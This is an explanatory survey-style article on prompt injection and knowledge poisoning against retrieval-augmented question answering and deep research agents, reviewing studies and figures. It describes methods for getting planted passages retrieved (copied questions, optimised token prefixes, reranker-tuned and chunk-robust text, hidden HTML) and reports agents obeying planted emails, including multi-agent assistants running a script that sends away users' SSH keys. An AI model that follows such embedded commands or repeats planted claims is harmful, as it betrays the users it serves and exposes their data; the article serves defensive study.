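# Injection attacks on question-answering systems that retrieve documents and split questions

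## How question-answering systems retrieve documents and split questions

Many question-answering systems built on large language models search a private collection or the open web before they answer. They add the passages they find to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a question is too hard for a single search, many systems split it into smaller questions, run a search for each one and combine the partial answers.

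An injection attack on such a system works because strangers wrote much of the text the model reads. Someone who can edit a wiki, publish a web page or add a file to a shared folder may be able to put words into the model's input without touching the system itself. Those words can contain instructions for the model, supply false facts or change what the system searches for next. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection first on its August 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third year running. Recorded incidents are still relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

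### From document to prompt

Most of the work in RAG happens before anyone asks a question. Software cuts each document in the corpus (the collection that the system searches) into passages, often a paragraph or two long. Microsoft assumes 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per passage when estimating costs in its Azure AI Search documentation. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Ammann, Golde and Akbik (2025) used vectors of 1,024 numbers in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

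When a question arrives, the system converts it to a vector too, and the retriever compares it with every passage. Ammann and colleagues write this as

$$R(q) = \text{Top-}k_{d \in \mathcal{D}}\ \langle f_q(q), f_d(d) \rangle$$

where $q$ is the query, $\mathcal{D}$ is the corpus, and $f_q$ and $f_d$ are the encoders that produce the vectors for queries and documents. The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. The retriever returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores, and $k$ is often 5 or 10. Note what the formula leaves out. It contains no term for who wrote a passage, or for whether the passage is true.

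Other retrievers use lexical methods such as BM25, which score documents by the words they share with the query and give rare words more weight. Some products combine lexical and vector scores. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) notes that commercial web search also ranks pages by authority and freshness. In web search, at least, a page's source therefore has some effect on its rank.

Vector comparison is fast because the system can compute the passage vectors ahead of time, but it is crude because the encoder processes the query and the passage separately. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower model that processes the query and one candidate passage together and outputs a relevance score. In one set-up, Ammann and colleagues retrieved 20 passages and kept the 10 that the reranker scored highest.

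Finally, the system joins the question and the surviving passages into one input, $x = [q; d_1; d_2; \dots; d_r]$, usually with the developer's instructions in front. The model generates its answer token by token, and every token depends on everything in $x$. The security problem starts here, because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the strangers' passages all reach the model as one stream of text. The US standards institute NIST (2025) explains that generative models combine the data channel and the instruction channel, so whoever controls the data can affect how the system operates. Developers can put markers around the passages, but the model still processes the text between them.

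*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from source to response into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, prompt assembly, generation, and response delivery. Text written by outsiders enters at the beginning of this path. It enters a private corpus when the system indexes a document, possibly months before the question, but live web search brings it in at the moment of the search.

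### Why one search is often not enough

Answering a multi-hop question requires a chain of facts from several passages. An example, about an invented product, is "In which city was the founder of the company that makes the Norvik heart pump born?" Unless one page contains all the facts, the system needs to find out who makes the pump, who founded that company, and where the founder was born. The company and the founder are bridge entities, which the question does not name but the system must identify before it can run the next search.

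A search with the original wording will mostly return passages about the Norvik, heart pumps in general, and perhaps founders of other medical companies. The founder's biography will rank low if it never mentions a heart pump, and the retriever can't search for it by name because the name isn't known yet.

Kang and Li (2026), in *DeFT-RAG*, ran 1,000 questions from the MuSiQue dataset against a corpus of 11,656 passages and checked whether the model received every passage that the dataset marks as necessary. MuSiQue (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) contains about 25,000 questions with two to four hops, assembled from connected single-hop questions. A single search for five passages retrieved all the necessary passages for 46% of two-hop questions, 7% of three-hop questions and 1% of four-hop questions.

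The answering model in that test, gpt-4o-mini, is small and old by the standards of December 2026, but this hardly affects the 7%, because in a single search the embedding model (here Qwen3-Embedding-4B) picks the passages. The choice of questions does affect it. MuSiQue was designed to be hard for single searches. According to *ConRAG* (2026), it includes a combination of sub-questions only if each one after the first can't be answered without the answer before it. The same one-search system answered 41% of questions correctly on MuSiQue and 80% on HotpotQA, an older multi-hop benchmark.

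Fetching more passages does little for accuracy because the extra text distracts the model. Kang and Li tested this on 92 MuSiQue questions that one retrieval step can answer. Going from five passages to ten raised the share of questions with all the needed evidence from 62% to 88%, but accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. When they removed the irrelevant passages from the ten, accuracy rose to 79%. Searching several times, with a better query each time, works better. Existing methods of that type gathered the full evidence for 19% to 41% of three-hop questions. Kang and Li's own system did so for 46%, which is a large improvement on 7% but still less than half.

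### Sub-questions written in advance

Splitting a question is called query decomposition, and the model (or model call) that does it is called the planner. In the simplest version, the planner writes all the sub-questions before any search. Ammann and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to write up to five sub-questions, searched for each of them and for the original question, merged the results, removed duplicates, and had a reranker score everything against the original question. On the MultiHop-RAG benchmark, this put at least one relevant passage in the top ten for 87% of questions. The planner wrote exactly five sub-questions more than 90% of the time, even though most questions needed only two or three facts.

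Large commercial products also work this way. In its guide for website owners, Google says the AI features in its search engine use a "query fan-out". For a question about a lawn full of weeds, the model might search simultaneously for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Microsoft's version also runs its subqueries in parallel. Its cost example assumes three subqueries per question and up to 50 reranked passages for each, so the system can consider up to 150 passages for a single question.

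A planner that finishes before the first search processes none of the retrieved passages. Microsoft's design is a small exception because its planner also receives the chat history, which can contain text derived from documents retrieved for earlier answers.

Parallel sub-questions work for the lawn example because each one makes sense alone, but they don't work for the Norvik pump example, where "Where was the founder born?" is useless as a search until the system has identified the founder. Some systems get around this by writing a plan with blanks and filling in each blank as its answer arrives. Kang and Li found several ways this can fail. One system, asked about the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme, planned a search for the composer's label instead and never recovered from the mistake. Others left the blank unfilled or put the wrong name in it.

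### Sub-questions written one after another

The alternative is to write only the next sub-question, search, answer it, and then decide what to ask. Kang and Li's system does this with three kinds of model call:

$$q_{t+1} = \text{LLM}_{\text{sub}}(Q, F_t), \qquad a = \text{LLM}_{\text{ans}}(q, P), \qquad \hat{a} = \text{LLM}_{\text{fin}}(Q, F)$$

Here $Q$ is the original question and $F_t$ is a table of the sub-questions and answers so far. The first call uses the table to write the next sub-question. The second call answers a sub-question $q$ using only the passages $P$ retrieved for it. This isolation matters for defence. The third call writes the final answer from the completed table. After each step, a smaller model decides whether the table contains enough information to stop. The loop ends when it does, or after six steps.

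Systems differ in what they carry from one step to the next. Kang and Li pass on only short answers. IRCoT, an earlier method that uses each new sentence of the model's reasoning as the next search query, keeps all the retrieved passages in one growing prompt, so the model reads text written by outsiders while it writes the next query. Keeping the passages affects accuracy mainly by cluttering the prompt. It also affects security, because an outsider can then get full sentences to the planner rather than only a name or a date.

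Kang and Li's system can also store its sub-answers and reuse them when a later question needs the same fact. In their test, this avoided a search for 23% of sub-questions. If the system stored the wrong maker for the Norvik pump, it could repeat the error when answering another user's question.

### Agentic RAG and deep research

In agentic RAG, the model decides after each reading whether to search again, what to search for, whether to use another tool, or whether to stop, so the steps need not follow a fixed sequence. *ITER* (2026), a paper on retrievers for such agents, traces the idea to WebGPT, ReAct and IRCoT, which let the model search repeatedly while working on a problem instead of only before starting.

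Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give a formal definition. At step $t$ the system has a working memory $\mathcal{M}_t$, which starts out with only the user's question. The model picks an action $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \mathcal{M}_t)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's policy, meaning the probabilities it assigns to its possible actions given that memory. If the action is a search, the system adds the result $o_t$ to the memory:

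$$\mathcal{M}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}_t \cup \{o_t\}$$

The loop runs until the model ends it or it reaches a step limit. A passage retrieved at step 2 can influence every later decision, including the decision to stop. Real systems summarise and prune their memory, so they may drop the passage but may well keep a summary of it.

Deep research agents apply this loop to long tasks and produce reports with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) names products from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit, and finds that such agents increasingly share a design in which they plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesise. Some divide the work among several models. In the Research feature that Anthropic built for Claude, a lead agent works out a strategy and creates subagents to search different aspects of the question in parallel. The subagents receive the lead agent's output as input and return their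 findings to it.

### Where outsiders' text enters

The table follows the Norvik question through a system that writes its sub-questions one after another and passes on only short answers.

| Step | Input | Outsiders' text in the input? | Output goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner asks who makes the pump | User's question | No | First search |
| 2. Retriever and reranker pick passages | First sub-question, corpus | Yes, directly | Step 3 |
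| 3. Model names the maker | First sub-question, passages | Yes, directly | Steps 4, 6 and 8 |
| 4. Planner asks who founded that company | User's question, maker's name | Only through the maker's name | Second search |
| 5. New search; model names the founder | Second sub-question, new passages | Yes, directly and through the maker's name | Steps 6 and 8 |
| 6. Planner asks where the founder was born | User's question, both names | Only through the two names | Third search |
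| 7. New search; model names the birthplace | Third sub-question, new passages | Yes, directly and through the founder's name | Step 8 |
| 8. Model writes the final answer | User's question, three answers | Only through the three answers | User |

A stranger's passage can enter at any of the three searches, and every model call after the first search is subject to at least some outside influence. If step 3 produces the wrong company, step 4 asks about the wrong company's founder, and the remaining searches may return genuine pages about the wrong person. In a system that keeps whole passages in memory, as IRCoT and many agents do, the "only" in steps 4, 6 and 8 no longer holds.

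### Commands and false evidence

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions, for example to get an answer the developer has ruled out. The attack requires no document and takes place within a single prompt.

In attacks that involve retrieval, a third party plants a passage where the system may retrieve it. If the passage contains an instruction to the model, that instruction is an embedded command. For example, a page about the Norvik pump might include a line directing the model to name a particular firm as the maker. Greshake and colleagues (2023) described this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and named it indirect prompt injection. The user has done nothing wrong and, as NIST points out, is often the victim.

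False evidence contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions will not find any. The page states in ordinary prose that some other company makes the pump, and the model answers from the passages, as its developer intended. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced the attack as knowledge corruption, in which the attacker adds a few texts to the database so that the model gives a chosen answer to a chosen question. Most later work calls it knowledge poisoning or corpus poisoning.

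The literature does not consistently distinguish misleading evidence from passages that carry instructions. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. NIST lists knowledge base poisoning as one technique of indirect prompt injection. Xu and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which the attacker first acts, so a document containing a command can count as poisoning if the attacker inserted it into the corpus before retrieval. A success rate for "poisoning" may therefore refer to either kind of text, and some planted passages contain both a false statement and an instruction to the model to prefer it.

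## How these attacks differ from injection into a single prompt

Prompt injection began with users typing attacks directly into a chatbot. In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside posted a translation prompt in which one line told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The developer Simon Willison named the attack shortly afterwards, according to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026). This kind of attacker reads the reply and can try again within seconds.

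Most of the controls that developers place on users don't help against the indirect injection that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. A developer can filter what users type, limit how many requests they send, or close their accounts, but a passage that arrives through search bypasses these controls. Some systems of 2023 did not apply their input filters to retrieved text. The harm is also different, because someone who asks who makes the Norvik heart pump, and gets the wrong company with a citation attached, has no reason to suspect anything, whereas someone who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer knows how that answer came about.

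### Reaching the model

Text typed into a prompt is certain to reach the model, but a planted passage first has to outrank the rest of the corpus. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that many tests of indirect injection skipped this step. In some, the user asked the system to respond to the latest email, which was the attacker's. Others required the user's question to contain special trigger words. Such tests measure what happens after retrieval, which is close to measuring direct injection. When Chang and colleagues used ordinary questions and 11 standard document collections, malicious text was never retrieved unless it had been adapted for search, in which case it almost always was.

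A planted passage has to both be retrieved and influence the model, and the two aims can conflict. The retriever ranks text higher when it resembles the query, and a command addressed to an AI doesn't look much like, for example, a question about heart pumps. *InceptionRAG* (2026) distinguishes prompt injection, which targets only the model that writes the answer, from RAG poisoning, which also has to deal with retrieval.

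The attacker may not know the question. Work on RAG poisoning usually assumes that the attacker does. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails for deep research agents, because the planner writes the queries and keeps rewriting them. An outside attacker knows at most the topic.

An attacker who knows only the topic of a question can sometimes predict which pages the system will retrieve. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions on 11 topics through open-source research agents and found that the agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages that members of the public can add to. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Some products display their search queries, so an attacker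 can also ask the target question and see what the system searches for. The attack in *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relies on this.

An injection typed into a chat normally affects only that chat. A passage planted in the documents a system retrieves stays there until someone removes it, and it can reach everyone who asks about the subject. An 11-year-old Reddit joke, not meant as an attack, once led Google's AI Overviews to recommend adding glue to pizza sauce, an incident that Zhang and colleagues recall.

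Deleting the page may not remove the injected text, because copies can remain elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues warned that a system with a memory could save injected text and bring it back in later sessions. A report based on a planted passage can also go online and turn up in someone else's search. Some people are already trying to manipulate AI answers. After an early version of Zhang and colleagues' paper came out, several online communities reported posts intended to do this, and a forum about medical supplements changed its moderation practices.

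### Working without an instruction

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Developers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models still had no reliable way to enforce this separation as of June 2026, according to Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor quoted in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

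Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would stop only planted commands. False evidence would still work because these systems rely on outside documents. *ToxicRAG* (2026) notes that this reliance keeps answers current but also lets an untrusted document influence them. Filters that look for commands have the same limit. Luo and colleagues used Qwen3.8-Flash to look for pages that tried to command an AI. It caught every page that contained a command but none of the pages from an attack that made claims without giving commands.

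Planted text can also affect what the system reads next. Greshake and colleagues saw an early form of this in 2023, when a model that had processed an injected prompt ran further searches for evidence to support it. They thought follow-up questions from the user might have triggered those searches. Agentic systems run further searches without such questions, so a planted passage only has to match one of the system's queries, even if it isn't relevant to the user's question. For example, if an earlier passage has put the name of the wrong founder of the Norvik company into the search, a page about that founder can be retrieved without mentioning a heart pump.

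### Who the attacker may be

Luo and colleagues classify attackers by what they can do. For each level, the table gives an invented example and how many of the 34 studies they reviewed consider it. Two studies appear in two rows.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing: there is no attacker | The model cites an article about the pump that does not exist | 1 |
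| C1 | Publish pages | A new website names the wrong company as the maker | 23 |
| C2 | Edit pages that belong to others | A comment does the same in a forum thread that searches already return | 3 |
| C3 | Control places in the search results | A compromised search tool adds an entry to every list | 2 |
| C4 | Submit queries | A user disguises a harmful request as academic research | 5 |
| C5 | Observe queries or network traffic | A search provider works out that a client plans to buy the pump's maker | 2 |
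| C6 | Control a supplier | A web-crawling service returns an altered copy of the maker's own page | 0 |

The levels are meant to run from weakest to strongest, but the order is only approximate. Anyone with an account can submit queries, which is much easier than controlling search results. The attacker at C4 is also the one in ordinary prompt injection, and the observer at C5 plants nothing.

Whether an attacker publishes a new page or adds text to an existing one matters more for defence. A new page has to rank well on its own, whereas a comment on a popular thread benefits from the thread's existing rank. A filter that blocks unfamiliar websites may stop the new page, but it will let the comment through.

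These levels describe the open web. In a private corpus, the closest equivalent to publishing is uploading a file or sending an email. Zhang and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can write to a proprietary or curated collection. That seems right for a reviewed set of manuals but wrong for a mailbox, where the attacker described by Chang and colleagues needs to send only one message.

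Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they can do. Two attackers who can both publish pages face different tasks if only one of them knows the exact wording of the question. Luo and colleagues want studies to report both the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's abilities, since success rates are otherwise not comparable.

### A simple model of success

For a planted passage to work in one search, the system has to retrieve it, the model has to adopt it (by believing the claim or obeying the command), and the result has to survive into the final answer. If $r$, $a$ and $s$ are the chances of these three events, each given that the one before has happened, the chance of success is

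$$p = r \times a \times s$$

With invented values of 0.1 for $r$ and 0.2 and 0.5 for the other two factors, the chance of success in one search is 1%. A test that puts the passage directly into the model's input sets $r$ to 1 and gives 10%, which is ten times too high for a system that has to find the passage first.

Zhang and colleagues use a two-part version, multiplying the chance that the altered page reaches the agent by the chance that the attacker's product then appears in the report. They can do this because the product appeared in reports only when the page had reached the agent.

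*CodePoisonRAG* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve examples before writing code, tested 50 programming requests that the researchers had not anticipated when preparing the planted examples. The system retrieved planted material for 8 of the 50, and the attack succeeded in 6 of those 8, so the overall success rate was $0.16 \times 0.75 = 12\%$. Counting only the requests for which the system retrieved planted material would give a rate of 75%.

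Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, found a similar gap in a product-search system that used Qwen3-8B, a small model, to rerank and to answer. They added a fixed instruction to the descriptions of products the system had ranked tenth. When they skipped retrieval, the product appeared among the three recommendations in 46% of trials. When the edited description had to pass through vector retrieval first, the rate fell to 17.5%, partly because the instruction made the description a worse match for the query.

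With several searches, the attacker gets several chances. If the searches are independent and one success is enough, the chance of at least one success in $n$ searches is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, this is about 3.9% for four searches and 18% for twenty. By this calculation, the more parts a system splits a question into, the easier it is to attack.

### Why the searches are not independent

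The 18% is too high for a lone passage, because twenty searches also bring in a lot of honest text. Choi and colleagues note that an agent can compare a planted passage with what it has already found, discard it and carry on searching. Luo and colleagues measured the effect of honest pages in an offline collection about invented products, using agents built on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. They planted three pages that called a mediocre product the best. The agents read at least one of these pages in every run and cited one in at least 99% of runs. Yet they chose the product in none of 100 runs when the collection held 18 honest pages on that type of product, and in 6 of 100 when it held only 6 such pages. The test probably overstates the agents' resistance, because the honest pages all drew on one table of scores, and real reviews disagree far more.

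Overlap between the queries also lowers the figure. If all twenty are near-copies, either all of them retrieve the passage or none do, so the figure can't exceed the 10% chance that a single query retrieves it. The same overlap helps an attacker who can choose which page to edit, because a page that the queries keep retrieving has an $r$ well above 0.1.

Other effects raise the figure. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *FORGE* that earlier poisoning attacks are built on the assumption that a misleading passage doesn't affect which questions the system asks next. In a research agent, it can affect them.

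Suppose the invented numbers stay the same, except that any planted passage the model adopts also redirects its later queries, so that they return planted text 80% of the time. The attack then has a $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 8\%$ chance of succeeding on each later search. Over twenty searches, the total chance of success rises from 18% to about 25%. Over four, it rises only from 3.9% to 4.3%, because fewer searches remain after the redirection.

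Planted passages can also support each other. Dilution works because genuine pages outnumber the planted one, and an attacker can try to overcome this by planting several. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) includes a test in which results that appear to come from an institution, a news outlet and a forum all back the same claim, though one attacker controls them all. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), an attack on a collection of 500,000 documents filled all five retrieved places with planted passages for 35% of queries, so the model had no genuine passage to compare them with.

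More searching can help or hurt, depending on the attack. Luo and colleagues found that an attack based on an invented buying criterion succeeded in 6% of runs with one round of searching and 12.5% with three, but the test was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

### What researchers have tested

Much of this remains unmeasured. Luo and colleagues searched for security studies of search and research agents published between January 2023 and September 2026, and coded the 34 that met their criteria. Only nine (26.5%) involve the planning stage, where a passage could redirect later searches. Seventeen involve retrieval, and 19 involve the stage at which the agent weighs its evidence. Five cover three or more stages, so most measure only one or two factors of the product. The review excluded work that deals only with closed document collections, so its percentages provide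 little information about private corpora.

Nineteen of the studies used simulated or offline collections. None ran an end-to-end poisoning test on a commercial deep research product, so nobody in this literature has measured $r$, $a$ and $s$ together for the systems that most people use. One reason is ethical. Zhang and colleagues could intercept the searches of open-source agents and alter the results privately, but OpenAI and Google run retrieval on their own servers, so testing the attack there would have meant posting false text where real users could find it. Zhang's team counted citations instead, and found that 12.1% of those from Gemini Deep Research led to pages with user-generated content. It is unknown how often Gemini would repeat a false claim planted on one of those pages.

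## Getting a planted passage retrieved

Most attackers build a planted passage from two parts to raise the chance of retrieval, the factor $r$ in $p = r \times a \times s$. The search text, usually at the front, resembles the expected question, so the retriever ranks the passage highly. The payload is the command or false claim meant for the model. Because the two parts are separate, an attacker can reuse a payload that works and write new search text for each question.

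*PoisonedRAG* (2024) set out two conditions for a successful attack. The planted passage must rank among the top $k$ for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when the passage is in its input (the generation condition). In the simplest version of the attack, each planted passage consisted of the target question, included to match the search, followed by a false paragraph written by a language model. With five such passages per question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. That number favors the attacker, because five planted passages can fill every place in a system that retrieves five.

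Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the attack with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. The attack succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and on 81% from HotpotQA. They think these figures are probably lower than the original ones because the original tests used a different answering model, Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available. That seems right, because retrieval still worked almost perfectly in the rerun, so the shortfall must have come after it.

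### Searching for a better prefix

Copying the question into a passage is a crude way to raise its rank, and it works less well when the payload is a command. Chang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) replaced the copied question with a short string of tokens optimised by a computer search.

Let $q$ be the question, $D$ the payload, $x$ the prefix and $E$ the embedding model. The attack tries to maximise

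$$f(x) = \text{sim}\big(E(q),\, E(x \,\|\, D)\big)$$

where $\|$ joins two texts and sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The passage reaches the top five if fewer than five genuine documents score higher than $f(x)$. The attacker can't see the corpus and so doesn't know what score is needed. The best available strategy is to push $f(x)$ as high as possible.

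The attacker doesn't need to know the embedding model's internals, only to send it texts and receive vectors, which anyone can do with a commercial model for a small fee. But there are far too many possible ten-token prefixes to try them all, so Chang and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, an established optimisation technique. It starts from a table that gives every token an equal chance of appearing at each position. The program draws thousands of random prefixes, scores them, keeps the best, and raises the chances of the tokens that occur most often among them. After some rounds, most of the prefixes it draws score highly.

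The method adjusts each position separately, as if token order didn't matter, and for many embedding models it hardly does. When the researchers scattered the prefix's tokens at random through the planted text, five of the eight models they tried still ranked the passage in the top five at least 80% of the time. A filter therefore can't rely on finding gibberish at the start of a document. The individual tokens often look harmless too. In a collection of financial questions, the most common prefix token was "business".

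The main test used 11 collections, each holding between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. The researchers took 100 questions from each and planted one passage per question. Commands without a prefix were never retrieved. On seven of the collections, a prefix of five to ten tokens got the passage retrieved almost every time. MS MARCO (Bing searches) and ArguAna (debating arguments) were harder, but 15 tokens typically raised the retrieval rate above 80%. On ArguAna, copying the question gave a rate of only about 20%.

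Larger and newer embedding models were no safer. On the financial questions, the planted passage reached the top five every time with seven of the eight models, and 90% of the time with the eighth, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. A prefix cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's model and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's.

Attacks succeeded more often when the genuine documents matched the question less closely. The size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of 0.75 to the question when the attack succeeded, and as much as 0.82 when it failed. Similarly, in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, adding more correct passages to Natural Questions reduced the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* from 62% to 11%, and a still larger addition reduced it to 3%. Popular subjects should therefore be harder to attack than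 obscure ones, such as a heart pump that only a few pages mention.

An attacker also has to know or guess which embedding model the system uses. Prefixes built with other models reached the top five on OpenAI's model at most 30% of the time, while prefixes built with OpenAI's model worked at least 60% of the time on six of the other seven. Keeping the choice of model secret may help a little, but the number of popular embedding models is limited, and at these prices an attacker could prepare a passage for each.

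### The email experiment

Chang and colleagues built email assistants on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to find out what happens after retrieval. They gave the assistants a mailbox from the Enron archive, a public collection of real company email. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten questions the mailbox's owner might ask, and the researchers planted one email for each. Although the assistants often reworded a question before searching, emails with an optimised prefix reached the top five search results at least 98% of the time. Emails with a copied question did so only 56% of the time in one of the GPT-4o tests.

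In the most serious test, the planted email told the assistant to run a script that would send away the user's SSH keys, files that give access to other computers. A single GPT-4o agent ran it in 4% of trials. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the rate was 72%, rising to 80% when the email contained both the prefix and the question. The researchers suggest that dividing the work hid the warning signs. The agent that ran the code received it from another agent and never saw the email or the user's question.

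The test more relevant to question answering used an email that told the assistant to give a fixed answer. The single GPT-4o agent retrieved the email every time but gave the attacker's answer in only 2% of trials, or 16% when the question was added to the prefix. An $r$ of almost 1 can therefore still come with a very low success rate. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and current models may well respond differently to the same email, though this should hardly affect the retrieval figures.

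### Filters on the query and the text

Chang and colleagues also tried three simple defences, none of which lasted once the attacker had adapted.

The first defence was to paraphrase the user's question before searching, in case the prefix worked only for the original wording. On most collections, this lowered retrieval of the planted passage by less than 10%. The attacker could undo this reduction by optimising the prefix against several paraphrases at once.

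Another defense was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so strings of odd tokens score high. The planted passages stood out at first, but repeating the malicious text made it more predictable, and its perplexity dropped below that of the genuine documents.

Masking random tokens in each document failed because the prefix often still works after losing some of its tokens. As few as five tokens can be enough to get a passage retrieved.

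All of these tests used plain vector search. The study did not include rerankers or hybrid search, which combines vectors with word matching, and many real systems have one or both.

### Rerankers

A reranker can notice what a comparison of two vectors misses, such as a question pasted in front of unrelated text. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. Their system retrieved 100 passages and passed the reranker's top five to Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. They planted five passages for each of 500 questions from Natural Questions.

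| Planted text | Success without a reranker | Success with a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Command to give a certain answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Claim that the correct answer is out of date | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| *PoisonedRAG* | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, full access to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The researchers trained the reranker on 1,000 ordinary questions from the same dataset, with no examples of attacks. It also made the system slightly more accurate when there was no attack. Before reranking, they added the user's question to every candidate passage, which many systems don't do. This removes the advantage of a planted passage that already contains the question. The table shows the combined effect of the training and this step, so a reranker without them may be less effective against attacks.

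The reranker nearly eliminated the plain commands, but a third of the *PoisonedRAG* attacks still worked. This makes sense because a reranker favors passages that answer the question, even if the answer is false. The new attack exploits this with a confident, focused paragraph that reads like an encyclopedia entry. An attacker with a copy of the reranker, even an inexact one, can also raise the passage's score further by changing about 1% of its characters. On HotpotQA, passages tuned for one reranker succeeded 66% of the time against another, compared with 73% against the one they were tuned for.

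Two design choices made the new attack less effective. When the retriever passed 100 candidates to the reranker instead of 40, the version without access to the reranker succeeded 63% of the time instead of 76%, because there were more genuine passages to choose from. When Yang and colleagues kept the trained reranker but replaced vector search with BM25, which matches words, the stronger version still succeeded 49% of the time, down from 72%.

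### Chunked documents and reworded questions

Systems retrieve chunks of documents, so a planted passage can be split, with the search text in one chunk and the false answer in the next. Neither chunk then meets both of the conditions in *PoisonedRAG*. The attacker usually doesn't know how long the chunks are or where they start. Many published tests avoided the problem by using documents too short to split.

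*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test, with longer documents, 128-token chunks and one planted text per question. With Llama 3 8B again as the answering model, the best existing attack succeeded on 54% of questions about the Harry Potter books. Rewording the questions reduced the existing attacks' success by a further 40% to 50%.

They then trained a small language model to write planted text that withstands both problems. During training, a program cut each text in two at a random point and scored the better half, which rewarded texts that still worked in pieces. It also tested each text against several wordings of the question. The resulting texts were about 30 words long and succeeded 88% of the time. Rewording the questions lowered this by only 7%. Success stayed between 86% and 92% with other answering models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success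 rate was 59% without the part of the training that dealt with the processing pipeline.

Chunking and rewording therefore protect a system mainly against attackers who haven't planned for them. A reranker used without further training lowered attack success only from 88% to 78%. Yang and colleagues found a much larger effect, perhaps because their reranker discarded 95 out of 100 passages, while this one seems only to have reordered the passages already retrieved.

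Hu and colleagues also showed that planted text doesn't have to be visible. They hid text in a web page's code so that browsers didn't display it. A system that had indexed the code could then answer only 2 of the 40 questions it could answer before. They present this as a way for website owners to stop others from using their content, but an attacker could do the same. Indexing only the text that a browser displays would keep out text hidden this way.

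### Searches the attacker did not expect

Just rewording a question doesn't change the fact being sought, but a system that rewrites a query using an earlier conversation, or splits a question into parts, may search for something else.

In one test in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a language model broke each target question into a series of natural sub-questions, which the researchers put to a chat system one after another. Before each search, the system rewrote the query using the conversation so far. With GPT-4o-mini, *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 44% of the time on the last turn, down from 62% for a single question. Its retrieval score, which combines the share of retrieved passages that were planted with the share of planted passages that were retrieved, fell from 0.96 to 0.65.

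The success rate of planted commands fell much more, from 94% to 17%. The researchers attribute the weaker results to query rewriting, but that can't fully explain the drop for commands. The commands' retrieval score fell only from 0.91 to 0.52, so about half of the attacks should still have worked if only retrieval had changed. The conversation itself may have made the model less likely to follow the command.

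Systems that search repeatedly did not show the same benefit. *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 60% of the time against IRCoT, which searches with its own reasoning, and 70% against RQ-RAG, which refines or splits the question. Both rates were higher than against a system with a single search. One likely reason is that the questions came from Natural Questions, where most need only one fact, so the rewritten queries probably stayed close to the original. IRCoT also searches for the original question first, which retrieves the planted passages immediately. Only FLARE did much better, at 11%. It skips the search when the model is already confident of its answer, which doesn't help when the model doesn't know the answer.

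The Norvik question is different because it needs three facts. An attacker might write a passage for the full question, while the planner first searches for "Who makes the Norvik heart pump?" The passage may still rank fairly well because it mentions the pump, but its words about founders and birthplaces make it a worse match than a page that only names the pump's maker. The third query includes the founder's name but not the pump, so a passage without that name will probably not appear.

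Splitting questions can therefore defeat an attacker who has prepared only for the user's wording, but it doesn't help against one who anticipates how the planner will split the question. "Who makes the Norvik heart pump?" is an easy sub-question to guess, and it is shorter and simpler to match than the original. It is also likely to come up whenever anyone asks about the company behind the pump. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested how often a passage aimed at a full multi-hop question is retrieved by searches for its sub-questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

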